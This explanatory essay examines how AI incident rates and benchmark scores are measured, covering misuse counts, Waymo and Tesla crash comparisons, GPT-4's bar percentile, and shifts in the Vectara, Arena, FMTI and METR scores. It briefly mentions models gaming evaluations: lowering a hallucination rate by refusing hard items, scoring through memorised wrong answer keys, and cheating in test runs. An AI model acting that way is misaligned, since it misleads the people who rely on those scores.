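### Deliberate misuse

Crashes happen during ordinary driving, so miles driven are a natural measure of exposure. The equivalent for a scam or a cyberattack is the number of attempts, which attackers don't report. Targets often don't notice a failed attempt, or don't mention it.

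Mengesha and colleagues ran into this problem with AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. Their best source was an annual report by the telecoms company Verizon, which collects cases from investigators, insurers and police. Confirmed data breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. At the large companies, 87% of recorded incidents were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. These shares are probably so high because companies deal with failed attacks themselves and Verizon never hears of them, rather than because nearly every attack succeeds. Dividing breaches by recorded incidents would therefore measure what companies report rather than how well they defend themselves, and Mengesha and colleagues left the case unclassified.

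Two plausible denominators can give opposite trends for investment scams that use deepfakes. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, a 1.5-fold rise. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, so the total is a rough stand-in for deepfake scams. The number of US adults who use the internet, about 249 million, hardly changed, so complaints per person at risk also rose 1.5-fold. But one industry source says attempts at deepfake fraud in call centres rose by 1,300%, or 14-fold. If scam attempts in general grew that fast, complaints per attempt fell by 89%.

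Mengesha and colleagues don't trust the industry figures enough to use them, and call the online population a weak denominator because it doesn't measure how many people scammers targeted. I would still publish the rate per adult, because it shows how much fraud the public reports. It can't show whether people have become better at spotting deepfakes. That would require a survey asking a random sample of people how many scams they had seen and how many had cost them money.

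For deepfakes in general, Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars that popular deepfake tools had on GitHub, a code-sharing website where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. Star counts are public and easy to update, but someone can star a tool and never use it, and one scammer can make thousands of videos with a single copy. The counts may show roughly when the tools became popular, but they are a poor basis for a rate of harm per deepfake.

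A count of the misuse that companies catch on their own systems needs a denominator too. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and gave no baseline, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Dividing by all of ChatGPT's users would produce a reassuringly tiny rate, because almost none of them pose a threat. Dividing by the number of conversations flagged as possible threats would be more informative, since it would show how often a flag leads to a referral, but it would still leave out anyone who planned violence without triggering a flag.

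## Comparing AI with people

An accurate incident rate can lead to a wrong conclusion if it is compared with the rate for a poorly matched group. Driverless cars are the best example because police have recorded crashes by human drivers for decades.

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo publishes their crash rates beside estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

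| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the vehicle being counted | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. Scanlon and colleagues (2024) calculated human crash rates from police records and official mileage estimates. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, compared those rates with Waymo's over 56.7 million miles.

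The last row of the table compares three Waymo crashes with the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The Poisson interval for three crashes is 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction could be anything from 85% to 99%. Even 85% is a large reduction, but the interval only accounts for chance, and the human column also depends on several choices.

### Which crashes count

An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80% lower than the human rate (0.6 versus 2.8 per million miles), but its rate of police-reported crashes was only 55% lower (2.1 versus 4.7).

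Counting every contact would reverse the result. Before NHTSA's rule change of June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while people seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), two of them from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, accounted for this by reading the companies' crash descriptions and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

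Of 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars from 2021 to 2024, 64 passed this test. Over about 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Counting all 372 crashes would give 7.4 per million miles, 83% above the human rate.

The test is subjective, and 39 of the 64 crashes were only a "maybe". Teoh and colleagues counted them, but leaving them out would lower Waymo's rate to 0.5 and increase the reduction to 88%.

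The study found no fatal Waymo crashes. But at the human rate of 0.02 per million miles, we would expect only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so finding none is weak evidence that Waymo's rate is lower.

Comparisons also depend on whether they count all crashes or only those the car caused. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did (0.04 against 0.43 times per million miles). Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40% less often than into the back of human-driven cars (0.26 against 0.43), though chance could explain that difference. Counting only crashes the car caused would therefore make Waymo look better, but it would hide any tendency of its cars to brake in ways that surprise the driver behind.

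### Crashes that people don't report

NHTSA estimates that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo adjusts for this by dividing the police-reported injury crash rate for human drivers by 0.68. Without the adjustment, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to human drivers shrinks from 82% to 74%.

The correction is reasonable, but it applies a national estimate to a few cities, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary by location. Waymo makes no correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries because no good estimate exists for airbags. People probably under-report some of those crashes too, in which case the reductions Waymo reports for them are slightly too small.

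Teoh and colleagues removed minor crashes from Waymo's count instead of adding unreported crashes to the human count, and found that Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (0.28 against 1.49 per million miles). Waymo's published comparison gives almost the same percentage, although its rates for Waymo and for human drivers are both more than twice as high. Comparing the Waymo rate from one source with the human rate from the other would give a very different result.

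### Which city and which roads

Human drivers in San Francisco had injury crashes at about three times the national rate, according to Waymo (2023). A driverless car that matched those drivers would look about three times as dangerous as the average American driver.

The results of Teoh and colleagues for police-reportable crashes vary widely by city:

| Crashes per million miles, 2021–2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
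|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo's rate in Austin is based on two crashes, too few to show much about how safe the cars were there. The overall human rate of 4.06 also reflects where people drive rather than where Waymo does. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives an overall human rate of about 3.8, which only changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

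The human crash rate used for comparison can depend heavily on which parts of a city it covers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues' study gives a human rate of 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's website gives 6.71. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, without which its figure would be about 4.6. Most of the rest is probably due to geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo uses the counties it serves and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and crash-prone.

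Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 90% lower than the human rate by Waymo's own figures (0.67 against 6.71) and 76% lower by Teoh and colleagues' figures (0.31 against 1.27). Comparing Waymo's 0.67 with the human rate of 1.27 mixes periods and definitions, but still gives a 47% reduction.

The human rate can also change between updates. In Waymo's previous release, which covered data to March 2026, the human rate for San Francisco was 7.25. Across all cities, Waymo's injury rate fell from 0.71 to 0.67 between the two releases and the human rate fell from 3.91 to 3.77, so the published reduction stayed at 82%. The percentage reduction is therefore a poor measure of whether the cars themselves are improving.

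Both sets of human rates exclude freeways, but neither fully matches the mix of other roads that Waymo drives on. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Nobody publishes the mileage data needed to adjust for this difference.

### Which drivers and vehicles

The human rates include drunk, distracted and reckless drivers, often in old cars. This makes them the right baseline for estimating what happens when Waymo's cars replace average driving, but not for judging whether those cars are safer than a sober, attentive person. No one can calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers, because no one knows how many miles they drive.

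The effect of vehicle age is easier to test. An insurance analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), found that Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers overall and 86% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. For injury claims, the reductions were 92% and 90%. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage.

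Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo's and Cruise's crash rates in San Francisco with those of human Uber drivers, who do similar work. Waymo's rate was lower than the Uber drivers' and Cruise's was much higher.

Driverless cars also have an advantage in injury statistics because they often travel empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but empty robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

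### Crashes or crashed vehicles

Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so there are fewer crashes per mile than crashed vehicles per mile. In 2022 the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, according to Scanlon and colleagues. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts each time one of its vehicles crashes, so the second figure is the fair comparison for its fleet. An exactly average fleet would look nearly 80% worse than average if it were compared with the first.

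This confusion may have affected reports about Tesla's robotaxis in Austin. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million miles. It put this at about four times the human rate using a figure from Tesla (a minor collision every 229,000 miles), and eight times using a figure it attributed to NHTSA (a crash every 500,000 miles). The NHTSA figure is close to the national rate per crash. Using the rate per crashed vehicle instead, the robotaxis' rate would be about five times the average. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the 14 crashes may include bumps that a human driver would never have reported, and many of the cars had a human safety monitor on board.

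### Tesla's miles per crash

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road. Tesla reports one "major collision" per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives Tesla's figures for its cars without FSD. Converting them all to rates makes them easier to compare:

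| Group | Miles per major collision | Per million miles | FSD's rate is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 5,300,000 | 0.19 | – |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2,200,000 | 0.45 | 58% |
| Older Teslas without those features | 855,000 | 1.17 | 84% |
| Average US driver | 660,000 | 1.52 | 88% |

FSD looks eight times as safe as the average driver, but 2.4 times as safe as a similar car with the same active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

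The US average also counts less serious crashes. Tesla records a major collision when an airbag or similar restraint deploys, but for the US average it uses federal data on crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. For Reuters (2026), a former NHTSA statistician recalculated an earlier Tesla claim of "10 times" using airbag crashes for both groups and got about three times. If the same threefold correction applies to the current figures, the average driver's rate falls to about 0.5 per million miles and FSD's advantage falls from eightfold to 2.7-fold. Teslas are also newer, with an average age of 4.1 years compared with 12.8 for all US vehicles.

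In November 2025, Tesla stopped including miles driven with Autopilot, a simpler system meant for highways, and its claimed safety advantage dropped from ten times to seven. The US average at that time was one major collision per 698,781 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). FSD's figure was one per 5.1 million miles, a ratio of 7.3. The ratio has since risen to 8.0, and more than half of that increase came from the change in the US average.

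### How road mix can create a safety gain

Highways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets. A system that people use mainly on highways can therefore have a low overall crash rate without being any safer. In this invented example, the AI system is 20% worse than human drivers on both types of road:

| | Human drivers | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 40 million | 90 million |
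| Motorway crashes per million miles | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| City miles | 60 million | 10 million |
| City crashes per million miles | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Total crashes | 340 | 168 |
| **Crashes per million miles overall** | **3.40** | **1.68** |

The system's overall crash rate is 51% lower than that of human drivers only because it drives a larger share of its miles on motorways. Applying the system's rates to the human mix of roads corrects for this: 40 × 1.2 + 60 × 6.0 = 408 crashes in 100 million miles, or 4.08 per million. That is 20% higher than the human rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

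Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data prepared for European regulators, provides real figures for making the same correction. It covers North America from January to October 2025 and compares FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features.

| Road type | Share of miles: FSD / manual | Major collisions per million miles: FSD / manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 63% / 46% | 0.118 / 0.213 | −45% |
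| Arterial roads | 11% / 10% | 0.144 / 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector roads | 22% / 33% | 0.383 / 0.760 | −50% |
| Local roads | 4% / 11% | 0.597 / 0.999 | −40% |
| **All roads** | | **0.200 / 0.507** | **−61%** |

If FSD had driven the same mix of roads as the manual drivers, it would have had 0.262 major collisions per million miles, a reduction of 48% instead of 61%. Road mix therefore explains some of FSD's advantage but not most of it. Unlike the invented system, FSD had a lower rate than manual drivers on every type of road.

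### The person behind the wheel

The remaining 48% doesn't show that FSD halves the risk. Drivers choose when to turn it on, and may prefer to drive themselves in heavy rain or confusing traffic. Tesla acknowledges that it can't adjust its fleet data for weather, congestion, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and describes the results as associations rather than causal estimates.

FSD's crash rate also measures the system and its driver together. If a driver grabs the wheel in time to stop FSD from hitting a pedestrian, there is no crash to count. The rate may still help someone decide whether to use FSD while paying attention, but it can't show how safe the car would be on its own. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. Using the longer window would add crashes to the count, though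 not all of them would be FSD's fault.

Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that these problems prevent any useful conclusion about safety from Tesla's November 2025 report. He adds that the worst crashes can destroy the equipment that reports them. He says a fair test might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

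Tesla defends the comparison with its own manually driven cars as "the most direct and statistically valid", and says the US average only reinforces it. It chose the towing data as the closest federal match to its own definition. But Reuters found that the same data also identify airbag deployments, so a closer match was available. Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters. According to zecar, Tesla's European figures of July 2026 use a better comparison group: Teslas driven manually with active safety features, in the same countries over the same period.

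*A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that independent researchers have to rely on manufacturers' crash figures, because police records don't show whether a driver-assistance system was on.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile is also a comparison with people, and it can change even when the score doesn't. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI placed that score at around the 90th percentile of test-takers.

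Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). The 90th percentile appeared to come from people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July and were trying again, so their scores were lower than usual. Martínez estimated where the same 298 would fall in other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
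| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers | below 69th | about 48th |
| First-time test-takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

GPT-4's score of 298 is above the pass mark in every state that uses the exam, so no percentile is needed to show that it could pass. The last row is the closest to a comparison with qualified lawyers, though exam essays are only a small part of what lawyers do. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers graded the essays, so the essay percentiles could be wrong for a second reason.

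### Human comparison groups in AI tests today

Developers still choose human comparison groups in very different ways. In a 2025 paper, Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human comparisons used in evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to support many claims of "super-human" performance. They also provided a checklist for researchers to explain whom the human sample represents, how they recruited it and what conditions people worked under.

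Research on driverless cars has a similar checklist, RAVE, which Waymo says is becoming an international standard. It recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash looks as large an improvement as going from 250,000 to 500,000, because both add 250,000 miles, but the first cuts the crash rate by 25% and the second by 50%.

Some AI evaluations now compare models with specialists. For GDPval, a 2025 test of work tasks from 44 occupations, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other experts in the same field then compared the professionals' work with a model's, without knowing which was which. This comparison is much more demanding than one with the general public, but the result still depends on whether a tie counts as a success for the model.

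Some benchmarks compare AI with the general public, and how they combine people's answers can matter as much as whom they recruit. The ARC Prize Foundation tested more than 400 people on the visual puzzles in its 2025 benchmark ARC-AGI-2. At least two people solved each puzzle it kept, so the panel as a whole scored 100%, while the average participant scored about 60%. A model that scored 80% would therefore be above the average participant but below the panel.

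## Comparing benchmark scores over time

Developers usually compare a new model with earlier models, not with people. The comparison is fair only if both scores are on the same scale, meaning that an unchanged model retested today would get about the same score as before. The best check is to compare the scores of a model that was run on both versions of the test. If they differ by more than chance would explain, the test changed.

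If no model took both, the published methods may still reveal a difference:

| What can change | How it can move the score |
|---|---|
| Questions | Harder questions lower scores, and leaked ones raise them |
| Grader | A stricter grader finds more errors in the same answers |
| Tools | Web search or a calculator lets a model answer questions it would otherwise miss |
| Attempts | More tries per question give more chances to succeed |
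| Models included | The average or the top score moves when models join or leave |

The number of attempts allowed can affect a benchmark score more than the choice of model. A model with a 40% chance of solving each problem would solve about 78% of them if it had three independent attempts and needed only one success (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). In practice, models tend to repeat the same mistakes across attempts, so the gain is usually smaller.

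### Hallucination rates that rose with the test

On Vectara's leaderboard for false information in summaries, the top models' rates rose from 1.3–2.9% to 1.8–5.4% between two editions of the AI Index. The set of models was different and Vectara had also replaced the test, but Stanford HAI mentions only the change in models.

In late 2025 Vectara expanded the test from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700. The new set includes much longer texts and difficult material such as technical manuals. The instructions now limit a summary to 20% of the article's length, and the software that grades the summaries was updated from version 2.1 to 2.3.

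Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* also changed its denominator. The old rates covered only the 831 articles that every model had summarised. The new rates cover whichever articles each model agreed to summarise, so a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult ones. Vectara therefore publishes the share of articles each model answered, and its chart of the top 25 includes only models that answered at least 95%.

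Several models took both tests:

| Model | Old test (August 2025) | New test | New rate ÷ old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.7% | 3.7% | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.0% | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.2% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.8% | 5.1% | 2.8 |
| Finix-S1-32B | 0.6% | 1.8% | 3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | over 10% | over 2 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% | over 10% | over 7 |

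GPT-5's rate on the old test was 1.4% at its high reasoning setting and 4.9% at its minimal one. Vectara's announcement doesn't give the setting used for the new test, so the rate may only have doubled.

Nine of the 15 models in Stanford HAI's latest chart were also on the old leaderboard. Their average rate was 2.8% on the old test and 4.1% on the new one. This increase understates how much harder the test became, because the chart shows only the models that did best on the new version.

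On the old test, the 15 best models had rates of 0.6% to 1.5% by August 2025, an improvement on the earlier range of 1.3% to 2.9%. Part of that improvement may reflect a larger pool of models from which to pick the best. Still, the AI Index's two ranges suggest that quality declined during a period when the best scores on a fixed test improved.

Even when the test stays the same, a difference in scores may not be meaningful. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* relied on hallucination rates from the old test of 1.4% for ChatGPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. On 1,000 articles, that is a difference of about one summary.

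### How much of the transparency drop came from new criteria?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives AI companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the size of their training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. The AI Index reports the 2025 average as 40, while Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds it to 41.

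*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used 100 indicators, of which 55 were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. Many criteria became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for a general description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier to meet. Companies now had to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, not all of them.

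Wan and colleagues list the new criteria as one possible cause of the fall, along with different companies, different reporting methods and real changes in disclosure. They don't estimate how much each contributed. Their company scores do, however, make it possible to separate out the effect of the changing list of companies:

| Step | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove five companies scored only in 2024 | 58.0 | 55.3 | −2.7 |
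| Rescore the nine companies present in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add four companies scored only in 2025 | 49.2 | 40.7 | −8.5 |
| **Total** | **58.0** | **40.7** | **−17.3** |

About 65% of the fall therefore came from companies joining and leaving. The 6.1-point fall among the other nine combines the effects of the new criteria, the new reporting methods and real changes. The new criteria alone could have lowered these nine companies' scores by more than 6.1 points, since real improvements could have offset some of the effect. The four newcomers might also have scored higher under the old rules.

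A change in who prepared the reports also had some influence. All nine companies prepared their own in 2024, but Wan's team had to prepare the first drafts for Anthropic and Mistral in 2025. The average score for the other seven fell by only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1.

The average fell only slightly because IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Seven of the nine returning companies lost points, and the median fell from 55 to 41. Some of them clearly disclosed less than before. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025, and AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data.

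The nine unchanged indicators could provide a fairer comparison. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) gives every developer's score on each indicator, and the 2025 team published its scored reports. Wan and colleagues give examples of how disclosures changed, but no average for the nine. A comparison based on so few indicators would be rough and might not represent the other 91. Rescoring the 2024 reports under the 2025 criteria would be better.

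The 2024 rise also needs careful interpretation, although the indicators didn't change that year. Companies could submit their own reports for the first time, and on average they disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. Transparency improved, partly because of the index itself. The six companies scored in all three years averaged 35.8 in 2023, 53.8 in 2024 and 43.0 in 2025. Their average fell less in 2025 than the headline figure did, and it stayed above its 2023 level.

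Stanford HAI concludes that AI companies "grew less transparent". That is probably true of most of the returning companies, but the drop from 58 to 40 doesn't measure how much less transparent they became.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the best score on the full set was 8%. Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but that model had tools and the model that scored 8% did not.

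The two scores show that the best available system now answers far more of these questions, but not how much of the gain came from the model itself. If tools added, hypothetically, 20 points, the model alone would score about 54%, still almost seven times the first result. Comparing the models themselves requires a score for Fable 5.2 without tools, on the same questions and with the same grader.

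The starting value of 8% was also low by design, because the exam's makers tested candidate questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. An independently chosen set of equally advanced questions would probably have given a higher starting value and a smaller multiple.

The newer version, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 refined questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it. This score is comparable only with other HLE-Diamond results obtained under the same conditions, so the gap between it and Fable 5.2's 74.2% doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is six points better or that scores have fallen. Removing faulty questions could raise a model's score and removing easy ones could lower it, so finding the net effect requires running the same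 models on both versions.

### Scores near the ceiling

A rise in accuracy from 90% to 95% is a gain of five percentage points, or only 5.6% relative to the starting score (5 ÷ 90), but it halves the number of errors. The halving is the most useful figure for someone who has to correct each mistake by hand, because it means half as much work.

Equal gains in percentage points can represent very different amounts of progress. One way to allow for this is to use log-odds:

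log-odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

The odds of a correct answer are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. The natural logarithm of the odds therefore rises from 2.20 to 2.94, a gain of 0.75 (calculated before rounding). A model starting at 50% would have to reach about 68% for the same gain. A rise from 50% to 55% adds only 0.20.

Log-odds stretch both ends of the scale, which helps when comparing models with very high or very low scores. But equal gains in log-odds may not reflect equal gains in skill. If the last 10% of questions a model has left to solve includes several that are nearly identical, one small improvement could let it solve them all, producing a large jump in log-odds.

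Wrong answer keys distort trends more when scores are close to 100%. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer would score 97%. For a model that never matches a wrong key, a rise from 90% to 95% then means that its real errors fell from seven to two per 97 valid questions. That is a reduction of 71%, not the 50% calculated from the raw scores.

A model could score above 97% on that test only by matching some of the wrong answer keys, perhaps because it had seen them in its training data. A higher score above 97% would therefore be a warning sign that the model could be less reliable.

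FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The exam's makers later put the share at about 18%. Either figure would make small differences between high scores in those subjects very hard to interpret.

### Ratings from paired votes

Some leaderboards have no answer key. On Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The usual formula for the probability that model A beats model B is:

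P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings. Voters should prefer a model rated 1,500 to one rated 1,400 about 64% of the time, but it makes no sense to call it 7% better, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change that percentage without changing any prediction. Ratings are another log-odds scale, on which 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten.

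Only the gaps between ratings matter, so the operator has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average rating to 1,000. Suppose three models are rated 900, 1,000 and 1,100, and a new model enters at 1,200. The average is now 1,050. Resetting it to 1,000 takes 50 points off every model, so the old leader drops from 1,100 to 1,050 without getting worse. Fixing one old model's rating would prevent this drift.

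New entrants can also change the gaps between ratings. The formula gives each model a single strength, but voters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The fitted ratings then depend on which models each one was compared with and how often. A different mix of voters or questions can have a similar effect.

Statistical adjustments can also move ratings. Voters tend to favour long answers with headings and bullet points, so Arena introduced "style control", which estimates and removes the effect of length and formatting. A model that writes long answers can lose points on the day the adjustment begins. An analyst comparing ratings over time should use adjusted figures for both dates or for neither.

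### Unpublished trial versions

A developer that tests many versions privately and publishes only the highest-rated one benefits from luck. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, the standard error of a rating is about six points. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions, the highest rating will on average be too high by about two standard errors, or 13 points. This raises the expected win rate against an equally good model from 50% to only 52%, but it can change the order of closely ranked models.

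*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. The paper argued that a few large companies benefited most from such tests and also received far more of the voting data. It estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

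Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related test rose 26 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%, which they describe as a relative gain of up to 112%.

The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could request private tests and that they published ratings only for publicly available models. They objected that a simulation in the paper treated all trial versions as equally good. If some versions really are better, choosing the best one is ordinary product development. They also pointed out that the 112% came from a test with an AI judge, not from human votes on the leaderboard.

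This reply is partly convincing, and new votes after release should also reduce any bonus from a lucky start. If a model gains a 13-point bonus by luck in its first 3,000 votes, another 27,000 votes would shrink it to about one point. But new votes won't remove the advantage of tuning a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, because that advantage is real on Arena, though it may not exist elsewhere.

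Versions of the same model can rank very differently. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation reached second place on the leaderboard. The version Meta released to the public was added later and ranked 32nd. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made the difference between the versions clearer, and they revised their rules.

Later in 2025 the leaderboard made style-adjusted ratings the default, which made it harder to win by formatting alone but created a break with the older unadjusted series. The change didn't address the main complaint about private testing, which the operators continued to allow. Wan and colleagues cite *The Leaderboard Illusion* in warning that leaderboards are often flawed. They also found that none of the 13 companies they scored disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

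### Linking an old test to a new one

When a test changes, the remedy is to run several old models on the new version and use their two sets of scores to connect the series. In this invented example, models A, B and C took both versions, while the newer model D took only the second:

| Model | Old test | New test | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0.81 |
| B | 70% | 51% | 0.81 |
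| C | 80% | 64% | 0.81 |
| D | – | 75% | – |

On the old test's scale, performance rose from 80% for C to about 87% for D, even though D's raw score was 75%. The new test is harder by about 0.81 in log-odds for every model that took both. D's 75% has log-odds of 1.10, and adding 0.81 gives 1.91, which converts back to an accuracy of 87% (1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.91)).

The converted score depends on the choice of scale. The three models lost an average of 18 percentage points, and adding 18 to D's score would give 93%. Log-odds fit this example better because the three differences are almost identical in log-odds but range from 16 to 20 in percentage points. Log-odds also can't produce a converted score above 100%.

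Scores on real tests are rarely this easy to convert. If a new model has a hallucination rate of 5% on Vectara's new test, the equivalent on the old scale is 6.4% based on Phi-4's results, 1.8% based on Nova Pro's, and less than 0.7% based on GPT-5's at the high setting. No single conversion works, because the new test changed the order of the models as well as the difficulty. Averaging the conversions would hide this disagreement, so it is better to publish two separate series and mark the break between them.

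Linking can fail for other reasons even when the new test measures the same skill. If the shared models all score close to 0% or 100%, their results provide little information about the middle of the scale. If the shared models come only from the top of the new leaderboard, as in Stanford HAI's chart, the link will make the new test look too easy. Old models may also have seen the old questions in training, which would make the new test look harder than it is.

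A company can change a model available only through its website without renaming it, or withdraw it altogether. Models with downloadable weights are safer for comparisons because anyone can keep an exact copy, though the prompt and settings still have to match. Repeated benchmark revisions also add uncertainty. Each link between versions has its own error, so a series joined through five links will be less certain than one joined through a single link.

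The best time to link scores from two versions of a benchmark is when the new version comes out, while the old models and grader are still available. The models run on both versions should cover the full range of ability and come from several developers. Recalculating the link with each model left out in turn shows whether the converted scores depend on any single model. If they do, the new version needs its own starting value.

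## Reading capability trackers

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers use capability trackers to follow AI ability for longer. Claims that AI ability "doubles every few months" usually come from one of these trackers, the time horizon, which the non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it would have a 50% chance of success. "Length" means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when AI agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people.

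1. **Time the humans.** METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. **Run the model.** The model tries each task six times, and software scores the results. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
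3. **Fit a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
4. **Find the 50% point.** The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.
5. **Draw a line through successive models.** METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date. A straight line on this chart means a constant doubling time.

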